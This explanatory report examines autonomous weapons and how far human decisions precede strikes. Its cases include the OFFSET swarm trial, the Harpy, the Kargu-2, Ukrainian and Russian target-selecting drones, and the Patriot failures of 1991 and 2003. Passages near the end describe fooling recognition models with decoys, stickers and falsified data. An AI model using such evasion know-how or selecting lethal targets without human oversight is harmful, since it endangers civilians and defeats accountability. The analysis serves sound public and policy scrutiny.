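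Someone has to decide before launch whether a machine that loses its link will go home, wait, or carry on and attack. The Pentagon's rule for aborting applies to weapons that cannot finish an attack within their commander's limits, so a weapon that stays within those limits may not need the link at all. Because jamming can cut the link, armed forces have a strong reason to want weapons that can finish an attack alone. But jamming is a better argument for autonomous navigation than for autonomous attack, since a drone that has lost its operator can fly home without choosing a target.

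Drones that cannot exchange messages can still coordinate by watching their neighbours, as fish do in a school, and jamming the radio would not stop them. But Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that such groups are very hard to predict. Protecting a swarm against jamming in this way may therefore make it harder for planners to know before launch how the swarm will behave.

### The OFFSET field exercise

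DARPA's OFFSET programme tested large swarms of air and ground robots at US Army sites built for urban warfare training. The last of its six field exercises took place at Fort Campbell in November 2021. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the commanders of one of the two teams there and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

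The team used small commercial drones and wheeled robots that cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. The machines had to search buildings, find a high-value target and secure it. The commander stood in a second-floor room of a concrete-block building and could not see the swarm, but wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the site. The two people who took turns as commander had helped to develop the system and each used it for three to eight hours a week, so a newly trained soldier might find the job harder.

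People planned much of each mission before it started. Engineers had written a library of plays, which the team called tactics, for jobs such as surveying a building or cordoning off an area. The team used planning software and a simulator to combine these into a mission plan with several phases. The first phase usually gathered information, the second located the target and the third secured it. During the mission, the commander launched each phase with a signal and added more plays by hand. The commander could choose the vehicles for a play or let the software pick suitable ones nearby.

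Adams and colleagues collected workload data in twelve shifts. Because of rain, four took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles. A chest strap recorded each commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise. Software turned these readings into a workload score every five seconds and counted a score of 60 or more as overload. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

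Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1%) showed overload, about half an hour in total. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, but more than half of it came from two shifts under the same commander. On 16 November, the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible while visitors watched. The next day, winds were strong and the mobile network connecting the swarm failed repeatedly.

| Time | Overload | What the commander was doing |
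|---|---|---|
| 16 November, 10:07 | Highest score of the exercise, 70 | Finding out which vehicles were blocked and whether returning ones had finished |
| 16 November, 10:23 to 10:25 | 2 minutes 10 seconds | Issuing new plays to larger groups of vehicles |
| 16 November, 10:43 to 10:46 | 3 minutes 35 seconds | Working out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries |
| 17 November, 12:44 to 12:48 | 4 minutes 15 seconds | Creating plays and trying to issue them while the system kept failing |

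Making plays on the spot was one cause of overload. Commanders' workload tended to rise just before they issued a new play, especially if they had to pick the vehicles themselves. One commander felt "red lined" when this went on continuously and the automatic selection was unreliable. In one shift, that commander had to pick out simulated drones from among real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew near the launch area.

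But the number of vehicles was not clearly the main cause of the strain on the commander. Two of the four episodes in the table came from confusion about the state of the vehicles, and the longest came from both new plays and a failing network. On the afternoon of 17 November, the same commander created plays for more than 100 simulated vehicles, which carry out their orders automatically and never block one another, and the workload score mostly stayed in the normal range. This suggests that trouble with the machines strained the commander more than their number did. Adams and colleagues analyse only three shifts in detail, so it is impossible to assign a cause to each of the 377 scores.

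The 3.1% is also uncertain. The noise meter kept failing, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values from a plausible range. The headset had no eye tracker, so for visual workload they used an average from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. An average cannot show when a commander had too much to look at. On the other hand, stress seems to have raised the physical effort scores, so it may account for some of the overload.

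In the single-commander shifts with workload data, the swarm in action passed 100 vehicles only when it included simulated ones. For example, on 16 November the commander sent out 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and the total reached 103 after the team had added 30 simulated ones. The largest swarm had 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles. Its two commanders split the area and sent out 110 vehicles. The commander whose workload the researchers measured was never overloaded and found the job easier with a partner. The other found it harder, partly because the two had to keep telling each other what they were doing.

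The commander also had help from colleagues. One passed on which plays to issue, and others ran the software that distributed the orders, watched for accidents and changed batteries. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided the work among five roles. Its swarm commander followed the situation but did not directly command the swarm. An operator turned the mission plan into plays, and a "health engineer" monitored the network and the individual machines.

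One of the commanders whom Adams and colleagues studied said that launching the prepared plan took fairly little work, although the first moments were tense because one wrong signal could have serious consequences. The commander also said that the interface offered no real way to amend the plan when new information or threats appeared. The team usually ran the plan unchanged, and the commander responded to surprises by creating new plays. Keeping the workload low therefore depended partly on how well people had foreseen the mission before it began.

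The exercise measured how hard the commanders worked. It did not test decisions to kill or measure how good their judgement was. Printed square codes stood in for civilians, enemy fighters and explosives, and the software identified each one by looking it up in a table. Robots "neutralised" an enemy by exchanging a Bluetooth signal with a beacon. The robots did not have to tell a fighter from a civilian by appearance, and the commanders did not have to weigh civilian deaths against a military gain or notice that someone was surrendering.

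Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real recognition software, with its errors and confidence scores, might increase the workload. Live video might help a commander check a target, but it would also take more attention. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. Inside buildings, the vehicles had no link, so a commander could not have used video to see a person before deciding what to do.

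## Which weapons already work this way?

The OFFSET robots attacked only with Bluetooth signals. But for decades, armed forces have used lethal weapons that strike long after people decide to use them, and some of these weapons contain no software.

### Landmines and the Harpy

A simple anti-personnel mine explodes when something heavy enough presses its plate. The plate acts as a very crude target profile, since a farmer can set it off as easily as a soldier. The person who lays the mine chooses where it will explode, but not when, because that depends on when someone steps on it. This may happen within hours or, if nobody clears the field after the war, several decades later, although some modern mines deactivate themselves sooner.

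People disagree about whether a mine counts as an autonomous weapon. An article from The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's teaching case for law students, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that if the term covers every machine that targets combatants without human oversight, it covers landmines too. The soldier who lays a mine is in much the same position as the user of an autonomous weapon, since neither knows who or what the weapon will hit. This is true even if one argues that a mine does not select anything, because it reacts to whatever presses the plate.

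Unlike a mine, which stays where it was placed, the Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar drone, flies in search of its target. A crew launches it from the ground into an area where it can circle for up to nine hours. When it detects a radar's emissions, it dives at the source. It needs to wait this long because radar crews often switch their sets off to avoid revealing their position. The launch crew therefore cannot know when the Harpy will strike, because that depends on when an enemy operator switches a radar back on.

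Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, concludes that the last human decision in using the Harpy is to launch it, which is not a judgement about a particular target. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, disagreed, telling Saxon by email in 2015 that a person takes part in all target acquisition and that current systems have no loitering mode. But its publicity described the Harpy as a weapon that loiters for many hours and autonomously attacks radars that are transmitting. The email and the publicity conflict, unless the email referred only to newer weapons.

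The Harpy's narrow target profile makes some mistakes unlikely. As the analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge, a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in a backpack. Most older autonomous weapons had similar safeguards. The International Committee of the Red Cross told the Geneva group in 2021 that armed forces mostly used such weapons against certain types of military object, for limited periods, in restricted areas without civilians and under close supervision. But it also saw military interest in more kinds of target, larger areas, longer missions and use in cities.

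### Planned air strikes

Pilots also drop bombs on targets that other people chose earlier. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an article on the ICRC's blog, Merel Ekelhof gives the example of an F-16 carrying satellite-guided bombs to a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The article is part of a research project that draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

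Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander examine and approve the target before the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, an estimate of civilian harm, recommended weapons and a weather forecast. Somebody loads the coordinates into the aircraft, and the pilot flies within range of the compound. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot presses a switch, and the bombs steer themselves. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or carry out a legal analysis. An Italian air force general told Saxon that on such missions the chain of command and the officer who approved the mission must ensure that the target is right.

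It is debatable whether this pilot controls the strike. The campaign group Article 36, like the American diplomats in Geneva, gives little weight to pressing a button without understanding the situation. But the pilot releases the bombs expecting a particular effect on a known target. Ekelhof thinks the pilot is the wrong person to focus on. Many people share control over a strike at different stages, so she would ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions.

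Ekelhof's example shows that armed forces were judging targets in advance of the strike long before they had swarms. The extra time can help, because staff can analyse a planned target more rigorously than one that appears during a flight. A pilot sent to attack an unexpected target may be told so little that they do not know what type of target it is.

But in the F-16 mission, someone in the chain of command has still picked out a particular compound and considered what is near it. Nobody does this for the radar that a Harpy finds. The difference autonomy adds is that the last person decides before the particular target is known.

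### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported on fighting in Libya a year earlier. Forces allied to the government in Tripoli had driven back Khalifa Haftar's troops with the help of Turkish equipment. This equipment included the manufacturer STM's Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes.

The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". News outlets soon suggested that robots had killed people autonomously for the first time.

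The panel had not established that. Because it wrote "or", its sentence doesn't specify which weapons hit the convoys and troops. Even a drone that can attack without a link may have had one, and an operator may have been watching the video and choosing the target. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel also did not state for certain that such a weapon had killed anyone. The Verge took the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to mean Haftar's troops, but in the original paragraph it seems to refer to their Pantsir air-defence systems.

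Kallenborn thought the panel heavily implied that machine learning had played a part in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London was less sure, saying the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but "we don't necessarily know if it was". He noted that the fighting also involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

STM, the drone's manufacturer, had advertised machine-learning software that could respond to vehicles and people, but after the panel's report it denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Kallenborn observed that a Kargu-2 looks the same from outside whether a person or its software picks the target. Without the drones' records or testimony from their crews, nobody can tell whether the last human decision came seconds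 before impact or at launch.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

The evidence from Ukraine is better, but most of it concerns a much smaller shift in when people decide. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, recounts in Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) that a Ukrainian drone lost its link to its operator in November 2025 and still hit what was probably a Russian tank. The operator had already selected the target, and guidance software steered the drone through the final stage of its flight. Russia fits some of its long-range Geran drones with seekers that also guide them through the final stage.

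One Ukrainian guidance module takes over from a drone's operator for the last 500 metres, which a drone flying at 25 metres per second covers in 20 seconds. The operator has already seen the particular target, so the human decision comes only 20 seconds earlier than it would under manual control, about the same shift as with many guided missiles. The operator may still lose the chance to call off the attack if a civilian car stops beside the target in that time.

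This is also the only use of machine vision that has become common, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Most drones at the front still depend on a pilot. Adevărul's *Un nou tip de război se derulează în Ucraina* summarises an article by the retired American general David Petraeus and the analyst Isaac Flanagan, who say that about 200,000 remotely controlled drones are launched in Ukraine each month. Both armies program some drones to continue when the enemy jams their signals. Petraeus and Flanagan think systems that work independently from launch are at an early stage.

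### Drones that find their own targets

A few reports from Ukraine describe a larger shift. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who co-owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist about a mid-2024 test near the town of Chasiv Yar. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets, according to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians by choosing their own*. The crew had no video or other connection to the drones. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." He said the drones had killed Russian soldiers and that his company had not repeated the test.

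If this is accurate, the crew's main safeguard was the belief that only Russian soldiers would be in the area. A soldier who lays a minefield relies on a similar belief, but it has to stay true for years instead of minutes.

The story relies on one industry source, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Two months later, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still qualified the story with "if confirmed". McAuliffe doubts that the drones selected their own targets, because some reports describe them as preprogrammed. Ukraine also bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, although officials were discussing looser rules with defence companies, according to Tom's Hardware.

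In July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been dismissed as Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukraine had attacked targets in occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses targets itself and has no radio link to a pilot. He gave no date for the strikes and said that Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from these attacks.

The clearest Russian example is the V2U, an attack drone reportedly fielded in early 2025. Ukrainian analysts took apart wrecks and found a small Nvidia computer for recognising objects, navigating and selecting targets. Wrecks from late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that would suggest an operator's control, and without a link nobody can approve the targets such a drone finds.

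Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence adviser, believes Russia uses the V2U to train its recognition software, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. If so, today's strikes help determine what later drones will recognise as a target. Beskrestnov also says Russia and Ukraine are still in the early stages of testing autonomous target selection in combat.

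### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone called a Molniya killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer (2026), in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, gives the fullest account. People had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its software was supposed to select the exact point to hit, most likely a propane tank. The drone crashed into a wall on the way and exploded.

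Ukrainian investigators give several reasons for thinking no pilot was involved. The Molniya drones they examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone was one of about six flying together, and none of them transmitted radio signals. Investigators found terrain images for navigation on the drone's unencrypted Nvidia computer, along with code that showed which kinds of object it would attack. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, said the drone's makers had trained it in virtual reality to track specific objects.

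The Times photographed the same type of computer in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. But the findings about the fatal drone come from Ukrainian officials, investigators and experts, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of that drone does not appear in the Times article. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

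Kramer's headline overstates the software's role. Before launch, people chose to attack the petrol station, and whoever trained the software had already decided that propane tanks were targets. The software only chose between objects at the station. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the drone might be only semi-autonomous, if the tanks there count as a specific group that an operator selected. McAuliffe also considers it less autonomous than the V2U.

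The drone failed to reach a target that people had chosen. Its software did not mistake civilians for soldiers. A pilot with live video might have steered round the wall, or called off the attack after seeing Bubynets run. But a pilot might also have had orders to hit the station, since local air-defence officials say that Russia has been testing such drones on pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations and on military recruitment centres.

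### Small groups of drones

Most of the drone groups Ukraine uses are small, and a person still chooses the targets. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article carried by The Straits Times, describes several. The Ukrainian company Swarmer reportedly had its first success in September 2025, with one scout drone and two bombers under a single operator. The operator finds a target with the scout, and the bombers attack it automatically. Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones.

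Pasika, a system from another Ukrainian company, Sine Engineering, lets drones find their own way to an area and circle there until an operator tells them to strike targets the operator has identified. One operator in Ukraine's National Guard says Pasika works well against massed Russian assaults, which might be too fast to stop with individual drones. As with Swarmer, the operator probably chooses a target seconds or minutes before impact, so Pasika moves the decision only slightly earlier.

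Armed forces have also long used simple rules to divide targets between weapons. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile entered service more than 20 years ago. When a crew fires several, the first attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on. V2U drones attack in a similar order, and their wings are different colours so that they can tell one another apart. If the first drone misses, the second takes over its target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn, and those behind may follow it. Planners set the order before launch, and without a radio link nobody can correct it in flight.

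The evidence for larger swarms is weaker. Russian military commentators described a Ukrainian attack on 13 March 2026 with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, but The Economist says only that swarms may have played a role. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, largely because the radio networks that connect the drones are hard to scale up. Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* reports Bondar's view that autonomous drones still fall short of their promise.

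### American and Israeli programmes

The United States is spending heavily on large groups of drones. The Pentagon has requested about $55 billion for 2027 for programmes tied to its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from about $225 million a year earlier, according to Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones as cheap attacks overwhelm*. The money would cover remotely operated machines as well as autonomous ones, along with research, training and maintenance, so the size of the request is weak evidence of when people would choose targets.

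In January 2026, the Pentagon released a video from the Swarm Forge programme in which several small drones hit targets in quick succession. The operator selects a target, and software from the company Auterion carries out the remaining steps. If the swarm loses a drone, another takes over its target. The operator still chooses the target shortly before the strike, as with the Ukrainian systems.

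Also in January, the Pentagon began a competition to develop the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would let one operator command a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. The Pentagon announced progress in November but will not publish results until the programme ends, according to *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the Pentagon's statement. DARPA wants to go further, with teams of robots that divide tasks and change plans without constant direction from one command centre, according to Spider's Web's *Rój dronów ma myśleć. Nie trzeba będzie sterować każdym dronem z osobna* (2026). If such a team can also choose what to attack, the last human decision may move earlier, to the launch.

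American officials present their use of AI as cautious. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the department develops targets mainly through intelligence reports, satellite images and other work by people. He insisted on "appropriate human judgment at every level", according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. The phrase does not specify when people must exercise that judgement, so a planner who approves a target profile months before a strike could claim to meet it.

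In Gaza in 2021, Israel used what The Economist calls the first combat drone swarm to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets. It is unclear how the drones communicated. Tracking people is different from selecting and attacking them, so this does not show that software chose anyone to kill.

The table compares the main cases. Where no source gives a lead time, the entry is a rough estimate from how the weapon works.

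| System | Last human decision on a target | Lead time | What people fixed earlier | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Where to lay it | Hours to decades | The weight that sets it off | Strong |
| Harpy | Launch into an area | Up to nine hours | Which radar signals to attack | Good on the design, though the maker's accounts conflict |
| Planned F-16 strike | Approval of a particular compound, then the pilot's release | Hours or more for approval, about a minute for release | Coordinates, aim points, estimate of civilian harm | Good, from practitioners' accounts |
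| Kargu-2, Libya | Unknown | Seconds if an operator chose the target, longer if the software did | Possibly a trained recogniser | Weak; nobody has established autonomous use |
| Drones with final-stage guidance, Ukraine and Russia | An operator's choice of a particular target | About 20 seconds over 500 metres | Tracking software | Good; the shift is small |
| "Terminator mode" test, Ukraine | Launch towards an area | About ten minutes, plus the search | The search area and the AI model | Weak; one industry figure |
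| V2U, Russia | Probably the target area or priorities set before launch | At least the length of the flight | Recognition software, terrain images, order of attack | Fair; Ukrainian analysis of wrecks |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia | Choice of the petrol station before launch | At least the length of the flight | Types of object to hit, terrain images | Fair; detailed, but from Ukrainian sources |
| Swarmer, Ukraine | An operator's choice through the scout drone | Probably seconds to minutes | How the bombers attack | Fair; press reports and company claims; the shift is small |
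| Swarm Forge, United States | An operator's choice of target | Probably seconds to minutes | How drones share and take over targets | Fair; an official demonstration; the shift is small |

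## What goes wrong when conditions change after the software is fixed?

A decision about a target can be right when someone makes it and wrong by the time the weapon acts on it. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compares a weapon in flight to an arrow. A good archer allows for the wind, but the wind may change while the arrow is in the air, so the archer has less control over a longer flight. In one of Devitt's examples, someone launches a weapon at a building, and a child then walks into the building.

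Devitt suggests it would be just for the weapon to abort by itself. But before the launch, an engineer would have had to write the rule for aborting and make sure the sensors could pick out a child. This protection also depends on somebody foreseeing the problem.

Conditions can change in seconds, as when a child enters a building, or over years, as when an enemy learns what a weapon's sensors respond to or an army takes the weapon to a war its designers did not have in mind. The American Patriot air-defence system failed in two wars partly because its software suited a different war.

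### The Patriot at Dhahran in 1991

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base never fired at the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the battery's software.

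Engineers designed the Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. A battery would operate for only a few hours in one place to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced missiles flying at about 3,750 miles per hour. By the time of the attack, the battery at Dhahran had been running continuously for more than 100 hours.

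After the radar detected something that resembled a Scud, the software calculated where the object should appear next. The system then processed signals only from that area, called the range gate, and treated any object inside it as a Scud. To place the range gate correctly, the software needed the missile's speed and the time.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. Its binary digits repeat for ever, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut them off. The University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* puts the resulting error at about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. There are 36,000 ticks in an hour, so after 100 hours the error was

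0.000000095 × 36,000 × 100 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO calculated how far this moved the window:

| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the window had shifted by half and the system could no longer track a Scud. GAO's distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far too much for the system to track the missile.

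In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the computer scientist Robert Skeel traces the failure to a rounding error that programmers had only partly corrected. The error had done little harm before, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and nearly equal errors in the two times almost cancel when the software subtracts one from the other. During the Gulf conflict, programmers added a more accurate way of converting the clock's count. About half a dozen places in the program needed the change, but the programmers missed some of them. The software therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole error of 0.34 seconds.

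The Army had two weeks' warning. On 11 February its Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the window had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The Israelis had connected data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had decided against recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down.

Officials assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time. They still corrected the software and released it on 16 February, but they did not work out how long it would take for the error to make the system useless. They could have done so easily, since a 20% shift in eight hours means a 50% shift in 20 hours. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

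Officials told GAO that wartime transport had caused the delay. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) argues that the correction had low priority because specialists did not expect crews to run the system for so long. Both explanations may be true. But crews could have avoided the problem without new software. Switching a Patriot off and on again took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock to zero, so a message telling crews to do this every eight hours would have kept the shift to about 55 metres.

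Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so a fix might not have saved the people in the barracks. After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to check for other problems caused by long running times.

### The Patriot shootings in 2003

At Dhahran, the Patriot failed to engage an incoming missile. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriots fired at missiles that did not exist and killed three allied airmen.

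The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the first shooting, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator as they returned to their base in Kuwait. The Patriot's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. People had based the criteria for such missiles on the many models available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad and matched a Tornado descending towards its base.

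The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. An engineer who doesn't know where the next war will be has good reason to write broad criteria, because narrow ones might miss an unfamiliar missile. By March 2003 the Army knew which country it was fighting, but the software still covered missiles from around the world. Aegis crews, by contrast, adjust their doctrine statements to the region before they sail.

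Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the broad criteria were one of several causes. Military aircraft carry a radio device that answers a coded signal to show that they are friendly, but the Tornado's had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the aircrew had no warning of it in the cockpit. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had to communicate through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace.

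The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and the Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system. Other people had better chances to prevent the shooting earlier, when they could have narrowed the criteria, loaded the missing codes or routed returning aircraft away from the batteries.

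The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly matched to the war. It would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. When friendly aircraft so outnumber targets, even a tiny error rate matters. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights, but those two made up a large share of everything they fired at.

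In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls an engineer at the manufacturer telling him that the rules for the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been a threat, and commanders in a nuclear war would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. The Patriot works in lower, busier airspace. When the Army first fielded it, its guidance was not to use automatic mode, but Hawley says that apparent success against Scuds in 1991 made the Army overconfident.

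As a quick fix after the Tornado's loss, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. About ten days later, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

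An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight. The officer may not have known, or may have forgotten, that the order would act as permission to fire. The commanders' fix had given an ordinary phrase this effect, and crews had only a few days to get used to it.

The Air Force then barred Patriots from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, which in practice took them out of the war. Later the Army added checks to the chain of command and taught crews to question the system's classifications. The British inquiry led to recommendations to check each aircraft's identification signal after take-off and to add a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was still too short and similar mistakes still occurred in tests of Patriot upgrades,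 especially when events didn't follow the script.

### When a trained model goes out of date

People could tell that the Patriot's criteria were too broad by reading them. A trained model has no such list to check, so people may not notice when the model no longer fits its surroundings.

Data drift is a growing difference between the data that engineers trained a model on and the data its sensors collect later. Some drift is unintentional, as when snow covers the fields, a new type of lorry appears on the roads, or an army replaces a worn-out camera with a slightly different one. The meaning of an object can also change. If villagers start using abandoned army lorries to carry food, the model may recognise every lorry correctly and still direct the weapon at civilians.

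In the threshold example, which had 20 tanks among 1,000 vehicles, 89% of strikes were correct at the stricter threshold. Suppose nets now hide many tanks, so the model finds 40% of the 20 instead of 80%, and unfamiliar civilian lorries raise its false alarm rate from 0.2% to 1%. The weapon then hits about eight tanks and ten other vehicles, so only 45% of its strikes are correct. The software hasn't changed, and the model's confidence scores may not fall, because a model can give a high score to something unlike anything in its training data.

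An enemy can also cause drift on purpose. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* mentions stickers on road signs and road surfaces that can make self-driving cars ignore speed limits or swerve into oncoming traffic. Soldiers have much stronger reasons to try similar tricks with paint, nets and decoys. They could also make protected things look like targets, such as by parking a dummy tank beside a clinic. Devitt describes an enemy who secretly feeds false data into a usually reliable stream. The crew would have good reason to believe the data, but could be right only by luck.

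Drift is hard to detect because an attack drone destroys itself along with its recordings. A drone with no radio link sends back nothing about what it hit. Its makers may learn that fewer tanks are burning, but they will not know whether the drones are missing tanks or striking buses. American commanders created a similar gap in 1991 when they declined to use data recorders, although their machines were not destroyed by use.

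Reports from 2025 and 2026 suggest that armed forces expect recognition software to need fresh data. Russia reportedly gathers it from V2U strikes, while the makers of the Zaporizhzhia Molniya reportedly used virtual reality. Virtual reality lets engineers add new vehicles or weather quickly, but the model then learns from a simulated petrol station, which may differ from the real one. Neither report gives error rates, so it is unclear from them how quickly such models become less accurate.

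### Fast updates and slow tests

Updating software more often should keep it closer to current conditions, but each update needs testing, which takes time. Suppose engineers collect new images just before they start testing a model. The table shows how old those images are while the model is in use.

| New model every | Testing takes | Age of the newest images in use |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 30 days | 30 to 90 days |
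| 60 days | 2 days | 2 to 62 days |
| 10 days | 30 days | 30 to 40 days |

The schedule in the second row saves time by reducing testing. In the third row, every model still gets a full 30 days of testing, but three models are tested at once, so the army needs about three times the staff and equipment. The images are never more than 40 days old, compared with 62 in the second row. An army with enough staff and equipment can have both frequent updates and long tests, but it still cannot react to a new disguise within a week.

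Testing takes a long time partly because dangerous errors are rare. To be 95% confident that a model wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles, testers must show it about 3,000 different ones without a false alarm. To rule out an error as rare as the Patriot's in 2003, about one in 20,000 flights, with the same confidence, they would need about 60,000 flights without a mistake, more than the coalition flew in the whole campaign. Simulators can supply that many test cases if they are realistic. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, has said that tests of a Patriot battalion need to simulate realistic types and numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

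More testing time is of little use if the test is unrealistic. Ding describes early Aegis trials in which threats came only from a predictable area, and aircraft leaving the range alerted crews that something was about to happen. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* found tests that relied on inaccurate models or never tried the whole system together. A short but otherwise realistic test of the Patriot in 1991 would still have missed the clock error unless testers had set the clock forward.

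Ding argues that accidents are more likely under the usual American approach, in which contractors agree the requirements at the start and users try the system only when it is too late to change the design. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer on Aegis who had served in Vietnam, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. His managers objected that space was limited and that the Navy had not asked for it. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes reported that an Iranian airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing, and shot it down, killing 290 people. Investigators disagree about why the crew got this wrong, but without the indicator the crew had to compare altitude readings themselves during the fight.

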